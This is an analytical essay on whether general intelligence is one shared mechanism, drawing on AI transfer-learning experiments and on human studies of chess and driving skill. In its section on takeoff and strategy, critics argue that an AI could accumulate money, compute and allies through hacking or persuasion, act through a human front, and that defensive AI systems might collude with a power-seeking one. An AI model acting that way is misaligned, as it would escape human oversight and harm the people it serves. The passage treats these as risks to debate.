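So far, general-purpose chatbots have taken over a lot of work that Drexler assigned to dedicated services, including translation. But a request for a translation is still a bounded task, even if the system can do many other things. In an update to *Reframing Superintelligence* after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler kept his framework and described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

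### How fast and how broadly AI could improve

If one mechanism produces success in every domain, improving it also makes a system better at AI research, and the system can use that skill to improve the mechanism again. The single-mechanism account therefore makes it more plausible that AI will undergo a "fast takeoff", a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adds an argument about diminishing returns. Suppose each further unit of effort in a domain is worth half as much as the one before. The total gain, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, never exceeds 1. If skills are separate, the effort produces this limited gain in one domain, and the work has to start again in the next. If 100 domains share a mechanism, the same effort could produce the gain in all of them. The author suspects that if skills are separate, strongly superhuman intelligence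 might never be worth the effort.

The halving is only an assumption, and the essay limits its result to cases where a prediction pays off like a bet, as in selling insurance. In a winner-take-all contest, a slightly better forecast can be worth a lot. A commenter added that the value of a bet depends on how good the other bettors are, so returns might rise steeply until a system overtakes them and flatten after that.

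A strong general learner might be enough to produce rapid, broad gains even if learning one skill didn't help with any other. Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't simply learn every domain, given that many copies can run in parallel. If 100 domains each needed 1,000 hours, one learner working without a break would need more than eleven years, while 100 copies would need about six weeks. Halving the learning time would reduce those six weeks to three. To an outside observer, the result might look much like what the single-mechanism account predicts.

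The copies would still need something to learn from. Drexler observes that even a perfectly general learning algorithm only makes a skill possible, and that limits on time, information and resources rule out competence at everything. Practice is much easier to supply for chess than for driving. Combining 100 separately learned skills in one system may also take a lot of resources, which is Armstrong's problem with combining specialists.

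Progress could also be fast with many specialists. Drexler thinks specialised tools could automate AI research task by task, speeding up the development of every other AI service without any one system improving itself. If he is right, the many-specialists account gives less reassurance about speed than the essay suggests, but more reassurance that new abilities won't take people by surprise, because they would come from separate development projects that somebody had chosen to start.

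Barak and Edelman doubt that rewriting software could keep improving AI without limit. Performance has depended heavily on computing power and data, so a system might mostly have to acquire more hardware to become much more capable. A critic guessed that doubling research effort cuts the computing needed for a given result to a quarter. If AI systems do the research, developers could then run four times as many of them on the same hardware, which is more than the doubling of effort that produced the gain. Each gain could therefore lead to further gains until returns fell. This conclusion depends on the fourfold figure, which was a rough estimate.

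### Whether strategy resembles chess

A system could surpass people in every field and still gain little power from it. Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that one AI performs far better than any human across many fields, but they deny that leading a company or a country is like playing chess.

Barak and Edelman divide tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and driving a car are short-term tasks, while setting a company's strategy for the next decade is long-term. The further ahead the prediction, the less a better predictor gains, until even the best does no better than a rule of thumb. Elaborate weather models, for example, are very useful for forecasting the next few days but nearly useless for picking out a dry weekend next year. In chess, sacrificing the queen for an advantage many moves later can work because the rules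 limit what the opponent can do. Barak and Edelman think that plans with this many branches rarely succeed when they involve millions of unpredictable people. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They think the important contest is between AI systems with long-term plans and humans assisted by powerful short-term AI.

Long-term skill should also be hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a useful signal. A chess program avoids much of this problem because it can take its moves back.

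Critics answered that long-term planning mostly consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant events. Language models learn a lot about how the world develops over years, although their basic training only teaches them to predict the next word. Barak expected that an AI working on its own for long periods would break its task into small steps, as a self-driving car would on a trip from New York to Los Angeles. He thought this supported his view because people can check each step. It also means that developers don't have to solve the 1,000-step training problem to get a system that pursues distant goals.

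Barak and Edelman draw evidence about people from Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and mayors 0.6, while doctors averaged 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

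That inference is weak. Suppose a top job requires someone to be in the top tenth for each of intelligence, charisma and luck, and that these are independent. Only one person in a thousand qualifies, but their average intelligence is that of the top tenth, about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The average would be far below three standard deviations even if more intelligence helped at every level. In the Swedish figures, executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest. Edelman agreed in the discussion that the point about executives might be the weakest in the essay, and said that good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find.

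Another critic argued that a person might read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, all of them summaries, whereas an AI running Amazon could examine the underlying records of what customers did. If the company's short-term AI systems do this for a human executive, she either slows them down or merely approves what they recommend. Something similar happened in chess, where teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone. As Barak and Edelman mention, engines then became so strong that the human half is probably superfluous. They argue that unpredictability limits how far ahead a plan can reach, but it doesn't limit the advantage of knowing more about the present and acting on it sooner.

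Barak replied that people choose leaders largely because they trust them to share their interests, so an AI would have to be much better than a human candidate to be chosen. Drexler similarly sees little pressure to hand strategic decisions over to AI, since speed matters less in those decisions and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Neither argument covers one critic's suggestion that an AI might get its way through a human front.

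An AI may not need to be a better strategist than people to gain power. Money, computing power and allies are useful in most futures, and recognising this takes no deep foresight. A system with ordinary strategic judgement and superhuman skill at hacking or persuasion could pursue them one short step at a time. Barak answered that such a system would be one more power-seeking actor among many, facing people equipped with AI of their own. One critic doubted that those people could rely on their AI. If the most effective systems all had long-term goals and stood to gain by cooperating, the ones meant to defend people might help the power-seeking system instead.

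## What would count as evidence that a capacity transfers

To find out whether chess and driving rely on a shared capacity, we have to change one skill and see what happens to the other. If a network trains on chess, then trains on driving and ends up driving well, the driving practice alone may explain the result. The chess training transferred only if the network would have driven worse or learned to drive more slowly without it.

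### Near, far and negative transfer

Transfer is *near* when two domains closely resemble each other and *far* when they don't. A driver who moves to a new city relies on near transfer. A chess player whose driving improved because of her chess would show far transfer. In *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games for AI agents, agents that had trained on some boards also improved on unseen boards with the same rules, which is a simple case of near transfer.

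The distance between two domains depends on what changes between them. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing a system on a new map, a new mode and a new game. A new map usually keeps the rules and controls, a new mode can change the objective or the opponents, and a new game can change all of these. They warn that the three tests don't form a scale of difficulty, because two different games may have much the same controls and goals.

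*Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) measures the distance between games by averaging the differences in their controls and in how their worlds behave. In one set of tests, the gain from earlier training fell with distance, from 19.8 points of progress at 0.47 to 3.9 points at 0.60. In another, it fell from 25.4 points at 0.23 to 12.7 at 0.34. Distance isn't the only factor, because a game at 0.34 in the second set gained less than a game at 0.47 in the first.

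*Negative transfer* occurs when training in one domain makes a system worse at another or slower to learn it. A drop in performance isn't enough to show this. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a small network on chess games without any checks, and then on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight. No piece can block a knight's check, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. The network's probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% in such positions, but fell from 39% to 35% where the only legal replies were blocks. Training on the same number of ordinary moves also lowered the probability in those blocking positions, so the drop wasn't specific to training on knight checks.

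### One algorithm, or one set of weights

The weakest evidence is that one algorithm can learn both tasks, starting from scratch each time. This rules out the idea that chess and driving need different learning methods. But no skill can carry over, because each task gets its own weights, as chess and Go did at DeepMind. DreamerV3, an example that Luo and colleagues use, learned more than 150 tasks this way with the same training settings.

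If one network can both play chess and drive, the two tasks don't need separate networks, but its weights may still hold two unrelated skills. Luo and colleagues therefore say that sharing a pretrained network doesn't demonstrate transfer by itself. We learn more by comparing the joint network with one of the same size trained only on the same driving data. If the joint network drives better, something about the extra training helped, though it may not have been the chess.

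### Measuring how much data the training saves

A saving in data is better evidence, because it rules out the possibility that the earlier training left nothing useful behind. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed a measure of this saving. It compares a network that starts from scratch with one that has had *pretraining*, meaning earlier training on something else:

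effective data transferred = data needed from scratch − data needed after pretraining

Both networks must be the same size and reach the same performance. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, pretrained networks on English text and then trained them on the programming language Python. After pretraining, a network with 40 million weights needed only 300,000 characters of Python to do as well as one that had learned from roughly 300 million characters of Python alone. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

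effective data transferred = k × D^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D is the amount of Python the model trains on after pretraining, N is the number of weights (excluding those that encode words and their positions), and k is a constant. Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the transferred data by 2.4, while increasing the amount of Python tenfold multiplies it by only 1.5.

The saving can also be negative. When there was plenty of Python data, the smallest networks did worse after pretraining than networks trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification* and say better tuning might have prevented it. They measured transfer only to Python and never in reinforcement learning, so we have no reason to expect the same exponents for driving. But the subtraction can still be done for any task with a performance standard and a way of counting data.

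Suppose a network needs 1,250 hours of driving data to reach a given standard from scratch, but 1,000 hours if it first trains on games. The effective data transferred is 250 hours. Now suppose another network first trains on random sequences of symbols, for the same computing time as the game training, and then needs 1,050 hours. It saves 200 hours without having learned anything about planning or traffic, so we can attribute only 50 of the 250 hours to the games.

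A difference of 50 hours would be easy to confuse with noise, because networks that start from different random weights learn at different speeds. If the hours needed to learn the task had a standard deviation of 100 between runs, researchers would need 32 runs in each group for a 50-hour difference to be twice its standard error.

Earlier research had found that pretraining on Wikipedia improved a network that learned to control simulated running and hopping robots. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared this with pretraining on random sequences, in which each symbol depended only on the previous one, with randomly chosen probabilities. The average score over 12 datasets was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after Wikipedia and 73.6 after the random sequences. With only the Wikipedia result, a researcher might have concluded that knowing a language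 helps with controlling a robot.

Similar things happen when the later task is language. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, pretrained networks on piano music, artificial grammars and *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. The best of these reduced the total training needed to about 60%, and even random numbers helped a little, but extra English text helped far more. By contrast, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that a kind of cellular automaton worked better than web text as a first stage of training. Researchers therefore can't easily know in advance which unrelated data would make the toughest comparison, so a careful experiment should include several kinds.

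The networks that Veitsman and colleagues trained predicted text better, but they didn't reliably do better on tests of grammar or comprehension. Similarly, a driving network might predict a human driver's steering more accurately and still crash just as often.

Marosi and Antal used a stricter control than random data. They trained chess networks without any signal about how to reply to check, then added either the correct replies or a version with the labels scrambled by a fixed rule. The real and scrambled replies were equally hard to learn from scratch, to within 6%. But for networks that already knew the rest of chess, the scrambled replies took between 2.4 and 16 times as much data as the real ones. Some of the saving was therefore specific to the real rules of chess, rather than a general benefit of earlier training.

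### Success without practice, and shared components

If a system succeeds in an unseen domain without further training, practice there can't have produced the skill. It is hard, though, to be sure that the domain is unseen. SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in video games, played some games that its designers had left out of its training on human play. But Luo and colleagues point out that the part of SIMA that processes images had already trained on pictures from some of those games. Only *Goat Simulator 3* was missing from both kinds of training, so it is the cleaner test.

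Failure at first sight doesn't show that nothing transferred. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) pretrained networks to predict the next frame of various games and then tested them on five new ones. None of them predicted more than 3% of frames exactly at first. After a short period of training on the new games, a network pretrained on two games reached 26.8% and one pretrained on twenty reached 35.3%. Having more recordings wasn't the main reason, because twenty games with two recordings each led to 34.0%, while four games with all their recordings led to only 29.2%. A test without further training would have missed the benefit entirely. (The result comes from a single pretraining run for each network, and the researchers developed their training method while looking at the same five games.)

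The most direct evidence would be an internal component that both skills depend on. Researchers could look for one by disabling parts of a network, as Jenner and colleagues did when they studied look-ahead in Leela's chess network. If disabling a component harms both chess and driving, while disabling other components of the same size does not, the two skills share that component rather than just being stored in the same weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses a related method. It keeps the pretrained weights in only one type of layer and resets the others to random values, which helps to show which layers hold the benefit of pretraining.

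A shared component might still not do anything we would call planning. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found that the first layer of many image networks learns to detect similar edges and blobs of colour whatever the task. Disabling those detectors would ruin both driving and chess played from photographs, because both depend on vision. It would therefore help to include a task that needs vision but not planning, such as reading road signs. Disabling a visual component should harm performance on that task too, whereas disabling a component that compares plans should not.

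### Other explanations for a gain

Training data for different tasks may overlap. A network trained only on games may have trained on racing games, and one trained on the internet has trained on driving manuals. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their English text contained some Python. Networks trained only on this text could already predict Python about as well as networks trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers then added that much Python to the text. If leaked Python had been the whole explanation, they expected the equivalent amount of from-scratch training data to double, but it grew to 4.5 times its original size. A leak of about 0.09% could still account for both figures if every character of Python was equally useful. But each leaked character would then have helped as much as 3.5 characters help a network trained from scratch, and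 the English must have supplied the difference.

Another way to test for overlap is to rename the terms in a task. Luo and colleagues describe SpireBench, a test that consistently replaces every term in the card game *Slay the Spire*. Comparing models' performance with the original and new terms shows that some of their skill came from what they had already read about the game.

Shared perception or language can improve performance on a later task even if planning does not transfer. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), researchers cut the later task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroyed most of their recognisable content but kept simple pixel statistics. Networks with pretrained weights still learned faster than networks without them. An experiment to isolate planning should therefore give every group the same training in vision and language before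 their training differs.

The pretrained network has also usually had more computing time. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a network on a large collection of video games, then compared it on a new game with a network of the same design that had the same data and computing budget for that game. Pretraining improved the task-completion rate by 10% on average when the amount of data varied. This shows that the pretraining was useful, but not that it had to consist of games. *GlyphBench* (2026) tests that better, because it compares game-trained models with models trained on mathematics and on programming.

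Engineers may also supply part of the skill through *scaffolding*, the software and instructions around a model. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that captions and written rules affected learning more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm did, and that removing the rules could stop learning altogether. Timing also matters when comparing chess with driving, because traffic doesn't wait for a decision. In a test of 100 small games that Luo and colleagues report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 75% when the games paused for it to think and 9% when they didn't.

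Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many tests. *ChessArena* (2025) found that chess training improved a language model's scores in a mathematics contest and logic puzzles, but some versions of the training lowered scores in programming or mathematics. If chess training had no effect and a researcher ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked like transfer. Anyone testing for transfer to driving should choose the driving test in advance.

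### Correlated scores and models that do both

Two skills can both improve as models get larger without sharing a capacity. If each of a company's models contained separate networks for chess and driving, and both networks grew with the model, chess and driving scores would be almost perfectly correlated across those models, but deleting the chess network would not affect driving.

Real models' scores rise together in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that models that were better at predicting the kind of text they had trained on were also better at predicting other kinds, with a nearly constant gap between the two. Size, data and computing time can raise many scores at once, so a correlation between scores across models of different sizes is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. To find out whether learning chess affects driving, we have to vary the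 chess training and hold the other factors fixed. Marosi and Antal do something similar by comparing models that predict the rest of their data equally well.

That one model can do both tasks is also weak evidence. Suppose the single-mechanism, general-learner and many-specialists accounts start out equally likely. Such a model might be 95% likely under each of the first two accounts and 80% likely under the third, since a large network has room for separate skills. Dividing each figure by their sum, 270%, gives the accounts probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, close to the 33% each started with.

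Now suppose that extra chess training immediately makes the model a better driver, and that the same amount of training on scrambled chess does not. If this result is 60% likely under a single mechanism and 5% likely under each of the other accounts, the probability of a single mechanism rises from 33% to 86%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend much on their exact values.

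### A chess-to-driving experiment

A decisive experiment could start with a network that already plays weak chess and drives to a modest standard in a simulator. It would then know how to produce both moves and steering angles, and wouldn't fail at either task merely because the format was new. Researchers would make many copies and divide them into groups, each with the same computing time but different training:

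- ordinary chess, until the network plays much better
- the same chess positions with scrambled labels for the best moves
- random sequences of symbols
- driving in other simulated cities

The last group tests whether the experiment can detect transfer at all. If practice in other cities didn't help, it would mean little that chess didn't help either. Every group would also repeat a few of the original driving recordings and chess positions so that it didn't lose its existing skills.

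The researchers would first test each network's driving with the weights fixed, in real time and without outside software to choose manoeuvres. They would score lane-keeping separately from merging and route choice, which depend more on comparing possible futures. Each network would then learn to drive in a new country, with snow and traffic on the other side of the road, and the researchers would count the hours it needed to reach a preset standard. They would also reset parts of the chess-trained networks to their earlier values, to see whether gains in chess and driving disappeared together. Finally, the networks in all the groups would attempt an invented planning task unlike either chess or driving.

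| Measurement | Single mechanism | General learner | Many specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight after chess training | Better than after scrambled chess | No better | No better |
| Hours needed in the new country | Fewer | Fewer only if chess improved the learning process | No fewer |
| Resetting the parts that improved chess | Chess and driving both get worse | Only chess gets worse | Only chess gets worse |
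| The invented task | Better straight after chess training | No better at first, but quick to improve with practice | Poor, and slow to improve |

The many-specialists column assumes that chess and driving don't share a specialist. If they did, perhaps one for comparing possible futures, training on chess might improve merging but not lane-keeping. That could look like the effect of a single mechanism. The invented task helps distinguish the two, because a narrow specialist would be less likely to improve that task as well. The invented task is also useful if training on chess has no effect on driving, since both the general-learner and many-specialists accounts allow that result. They differ mainly in how quickly the network should learn something unfamiliar.

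If the chess group drove worse, the network might be too small to hold both skills. Repeating the experiment with a larger network would test this, because the drop in driving performance should then shrink. The researchers should also test whether learning to drive improves chess. Hernandez and colleagues treat the closeness of two domains as depending on which comes first, so driving might help chess even if chess did nothing for driving.

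## Chess skill, driving skill and general ability in people

Many people can both play chess and drive, so one system can do both. Researchers can't reset part of a person's brain to see which skills disappear, so they compare thousands of people's test scores, teach chess to some children and not others, and study patients with brain damage. They have found three things that are easy to confuse: able people tend to learn many things well, practice at one skill seldom improves very different ones, and experts rely heavily on stored patterns from their own domain.

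### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at completing a pattern of shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported these correlations in 1904. The *general factor*, or g, is a statistical summary of them. In effect, it is a weighted average of a person's scores, with the most weight on the tests that correlate best with the rest.

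Psychologists also group tests by narrower abilities, such as *fluid ability*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes John Carroll's analysis of 450 sets of test results. He found support for a general factor of fluid ability, and tests of inductive and deductive reasoning measured it best.

The traditional explanation of g is a common cause, such as the speed at which the brain processes information. If two tests each correlate at 0.62 with this cause and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38.

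In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations could arise without a common cause, if abilities strengthen one another during development. A child who knows more words can follow a harder explanation, and a child who reasons better can work out what more new words mean. In their model, the abilities eventually settle at levels that satisfy:

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij × x_j

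Here x_i is a person's final level of ability i, K_i is the level it would have reached without the other abilities, and M_ij is the amount each unit of another ability j adds to it. If each unit of either of two abilities adds 0.2 to the other, and their unaided levels vary equally across people but are uncorrelated, the correlation between the final levels is 2 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), which is also 0.38.

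So testing people once can't show whether abilities strengthen each other or share a common cause. Testing them repeatedly is more informative. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who had taken tests of vocabulary and reasoning twice. Those who started with higher scores in either ability gained more in the other. This is what we would expect if the abilities strengthen each other, although a common cause that affected growth as well as starting levels might produce something similar.

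A common cause might be faster learning, or better health and nutrition, rather than a single process for solving problems. Such a cause could improve many separate mechanisms at once, just as a faster computer might speed up two unrelated programs. The general factor is therefore compatible with all three accounts, though anyone who holds the many-specialists account has to explain why a person's specialists tend to be good or bad together.

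### Cognitive ability and chess skill

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The correlation with chess skill was 0.24 for fluid reasoning, 0.22 for acquired knowledge, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.24 for processing speed. Each ability accounts for about 5% or 6% of the variation in chess skill. Full-scale IQ had a correlation of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. However, that figure came from just six results, including a correlation of −0.51 in one sample of elite young players. Without that sample, the correlation was 0.24.

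A correlation of 0.24 means that someone one standard deviation above average in ability is, on average, 0.24 standard deviations above average in chess. If chess ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, as the Elo system assumes, that is 48 points, enough to score about 57% against an average player.

The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 in young people but 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players but 0.14 in ranked ones. One possible reason is that beginners have to reason their way through most positions, while experienced players recognise more of them. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that practice eventually makes general ability irrelevant to expert performance.

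Burgoyne and colleagues are cautious about this because all the adults were ranked and most of the young people weren't. The ranked players also had official ratings, while nearly all the unranked ones took a chess test. In addition, the ranked samples had an unusually narrow spread of ratings, with an average standard deviation of 148, which makes correlations smaller. The usual correction would raise 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below 0.32, but it doesn't address the differences in age and in how skill was measured.

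Visuospatial tests had a correlation of only 0.13 with chess skill, and 0.03 among adults, though spatial ability might seem a likely link between chess and driving because both involve keeping track of where things are and where they could go next. Tests with numerical content had the highest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35.

General ability also predicts success at other things people learn. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, found an average correlation of 0.16 with job performance across 153 samples, before correcting for measurement error. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, players' ranks in a video game correlated at 0.44 with fluid intelligence, although the plausible range was wide, from 0.24 to 0.60. Able people seem to have an advantage in many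 domains, but usually not a large one, and general ability leaves most of the differences between individuals unexplained.

### Teaching chess to children

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). Either chess makes people cleverer or clever people are more likely to take it up and stick with it.

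Not every comparison shows this difference. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found a significant advantage on just one, about as many as chance alone would produce. But a study of that size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. The two groups also had similar general knowledge, so the comparison may have excluded part of the usual difference.

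Experiments can separate the two explanations by teaching chess to some children and comparing them with others. Sala and Gobet combined many such studies. Chess lessons appeared to raise scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. The overall gain would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

Most of these studies used a *passive* control group, whose members carried on as usual. The chess pupils might have done better because they were excited by a new activity or expected to improve. An *active* control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have these advantages. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and the benefit in that study was 0.10 standard deviations.

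Much more evidence comes from music lessons and from exercises that train *working memory*, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The average benefit of music lessons for other skills was 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, but 0.03 compared with active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Active control groups don't make every effect disappear, since working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

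The best-known chess trial involved 100 English primary schools. Pupils in half of the schools had 30 hours of chess lessons, and a year later they were no better at mathematics than the others. Because the control schools carried on as normal, the novelty of the lessons could also have raised the chess pupils' scores, though any short-lived gain could have faded before the test.

Sala and Gobet conclude that far transfer "remains a chimera". The music and memory results are strong evidence that far transfer is small. The direct evidence for chess is more limited, and a school chess course is very short compared with the years a master spends on the game. None of these studies tested driving, but driving has even less in common with chess than mathematics does.

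This counts against a single mechanism that improves with practice. If playing chess strengthened a general process for comparing possible futures, it should raise scores on reasoning tests at least somewhat. But people could still use a shared process that practice doesn't improve. Height, for example, helps in both basketball and volleyball, but playing basketball doesn't make adults taller.

The experiments also do not rule out abilities that strengthen one another slightly. In the two-ability example, each unit gained in one ability eventually adds 0.2 units to the other. If working-memory training raises memory by 0.45 standard deviations, it should then raise the other ability by 0.09, which is within the margin of error of the result with active control groups (−0.05 to 0.15). The same modest coupling could therefore produce a correlation of 0.38 between two abilities even though training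 one would barely improve the other.

These studies are a poor test of the general-learner account because they mostly measured what children could do after their lessons, not how fast they then learned something unfamiliar. A child who had learned how to study a difficult subject might score no higher at first but still learn the next subject faster.

### What chess masters remember

Chess knowledge transfers poorly to other tasks partly because much of it is about chess positions. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all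 three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

A better memory alone would have helped the master remember more pieces on both kinds of board. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Four chunks of four pieces each would account for all 16 and fit easily into a short-term memory that holds about seven items. According to Sala and Gobet, an expert knows tens of thousands of chunks.

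Three players is a tiny sample, but later experiments confirmed the large difference on real positions. They also found a small advantage for strong players on random ones, correcting the earlier result. This still fits the idea of chunks, because a few familiar groups will appear by chance even on a random board. A more serious problem was that players sometimes remembered more chunks than the theory allowed. As *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* explains, researchers extended the theory by proposing that experts also store larger structures called *templates*, which they retrieve from long-term memory.

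Remembering a position isn't the same as finding a good move, so masters also calculate, using the patterns they recognise to decide which moves to consider. Memory of chess positions is useless for driving, so a master who takes up driving has to build a new store of patterns from nothing.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that people apply one unchanged process to every domain, unless that process does little without the right stored knowledge. The other two accounts both predict a separate store of knowledge for each domain. Of the two, the general-learner account more easily explains why people can build a store for almost any subject they study long enough, including ones as recent as chess.

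### Cognitive ability and driving

Driving skill is harder to measure than chess skill because drivers have no rating system, and crashes are rare and partly due to luck. In a group of 147 young Australian drivers, 85% had never crashed, apart from minor accidents while parking or reversing. Researchers therefore often use driving tests, simulators or tests of *hazard perception*, the ability to spot a dangerous situation early enough to avoid it.

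Very large samples can still reveal a link between test scores and crashes. In Sweden, more than 1.1 million men took an IQ test in early adulthood, and hospital records covered the next 24 years on average. The rate of admission for road-accident injuries was about 25% higher for each standard deviation lower a man scored, after adjustment for factors such as social background. The corresponding increases were 36% for injuries from fire and 53% for poisoning. The link between test scores and injuries is therefore not specific to driving, and it may reflect caution or living conditions as much as skill. The road injuries also included those of men who weren't driving.

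Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues looked at skill more directly in *Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers*. Their 147 Australian participants, aged 17 to 27, watched 30 videos filmed from a moving car and clicked on any road user likely to force the driver to brake or swerve. They also took tests of working memory, task switching and *useful field of view*, which measures the shortest display time at which people can identify a vehicle in the middle and locate another near the edge.

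None of these tests predicted how quickly the drivers spotted hazards. The only predictor was a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as forgetting appointments, and its effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.19). Goodhew and colleagues suggest that spotting hazards depends on whether young drivers use their abilities, not on how much ability they have. That is plausible, but the study can't rule out small effects of ability. It was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 almost every time, but would have missed one of 0.15 more than half the time. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one between fluid reasoning and chess skill in adults.

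The results differ for older people. Stefanidis, Mieran and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive correlates of reduced driving performance in healthy older adults*, reviewed 18 studies of people aged 60 and over and could combine 12 of them. Driving performance had a small-to-moderate correlation with reaction time, and moderate correlations with the harder versions of the useful-field-of-view test, copying patterns with blocks, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. In *Cognitive predictors of unsafe driving in older drivers*, which combined 21 studies, the best predictors of on-road driving also included useful field of view and a complex reaction-time task.

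One explanation for the contrast is that driving needs a certain amount of attention and speed, and having more helps very little. Engineers design roads for people of ordinary ability, and most adults who want a driving licence eventually get one. Most healthy young adults have enough attention and speed, so their test scores are a poor guide to their driving, while some older people no longer have enough. Chess has no such ceiling, since a stronger opponent can always exploit a slightly worse move.

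Experience also matters. The hazard test can distinguish young novices from experienced middle-aged drivers, who may have learned to recognise early signs of danger, such as a ball rolling out from between parked cars. Drivers may learn these signs much as chess masters learn chunks. However, the two groups also differ in age and probably in caution, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

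Processing speed is perhaps the best candidate for an ability that helps with both chess and driving, as it correlates somewhat with chess skill and with older people's driving. But a shared ability could exist and still be hard to detect. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill and 0.2 with driving skill, and nothing else links the two. The correlation between chess and driving skill would then be 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which would make chess skill almost useless for predicting how well someone drives. Researchers would need to test roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

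### Brain regions that many tasks use

Brain damage can destroy face recognition and leave object recognition intact, but some regions of the frontal and parietal lobes have a much broader role. They become more active when almost any task gets harder, including arithmetic, remembering locations and resisting a habitual response. The neuroscientist John Duncan named these regions the *multiple-demand system*.

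Averaging brain scans from different people can make neighbouring regions look like one. In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher avoided this problem by examining each person's scans separately. They compared easy and hard versions of seven tasks and found that largely the same regions responded to difficulty in all of them.

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Studies of patients with brain damage give better evidence of dependence. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage in different parts of the brain. The more damage a patient had in the multiple-demand regions, the more fluid intelligence they had lost. Damage elsewhere did not predict the loss in the same way.

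This is the best evidence that people have a shared component of some kind, but it doesn't show that the component solves the problems. The smallest area that a typical scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks could activate the same spot while using different cells. Even if both tasks use the same cells, those cells might only keep track of the current goal and direct attention to the next step, while specialised regions do the rest of the work.

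The specialised regions also change with practice. Merim Bilalić and colleagues reported in 2011 that a part of the brain known for responding to faces was more sensitive to chess positions in experts than in novices. But activity in the multiple-demand regions often falls as a task becomes familiar. A learner driver who has to think about every gear change can barely hold a conversation, while most experienced drivers can chat on an easy road.

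People may therefore rely on shared regions most while they are learning, and on domain-specific knowledge once they are skilled. That would fit the general-learner account well, and would also explain why reasoning ability seems to matter more for beginners at chess than for ranked players. If so, damage to the multiple-demand regions should make it much harder to learn chess or driving, but do less harm to a chess master's play in familiar openings or an experienced driver's trip to the local shops. The master and the driver should both still struggle when something unexpected happens.

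## Transfer between games and other tasks in AI systems

Transfer is easier to test in neural networks than in people because researchers can copy a network's weights after it has learned one game. Experiments often find transfer between similar games. Evidence is weaker that learning a game helps with a very different task, partly because improvement on that task can have many other causes.

### One algorithm, separate networks

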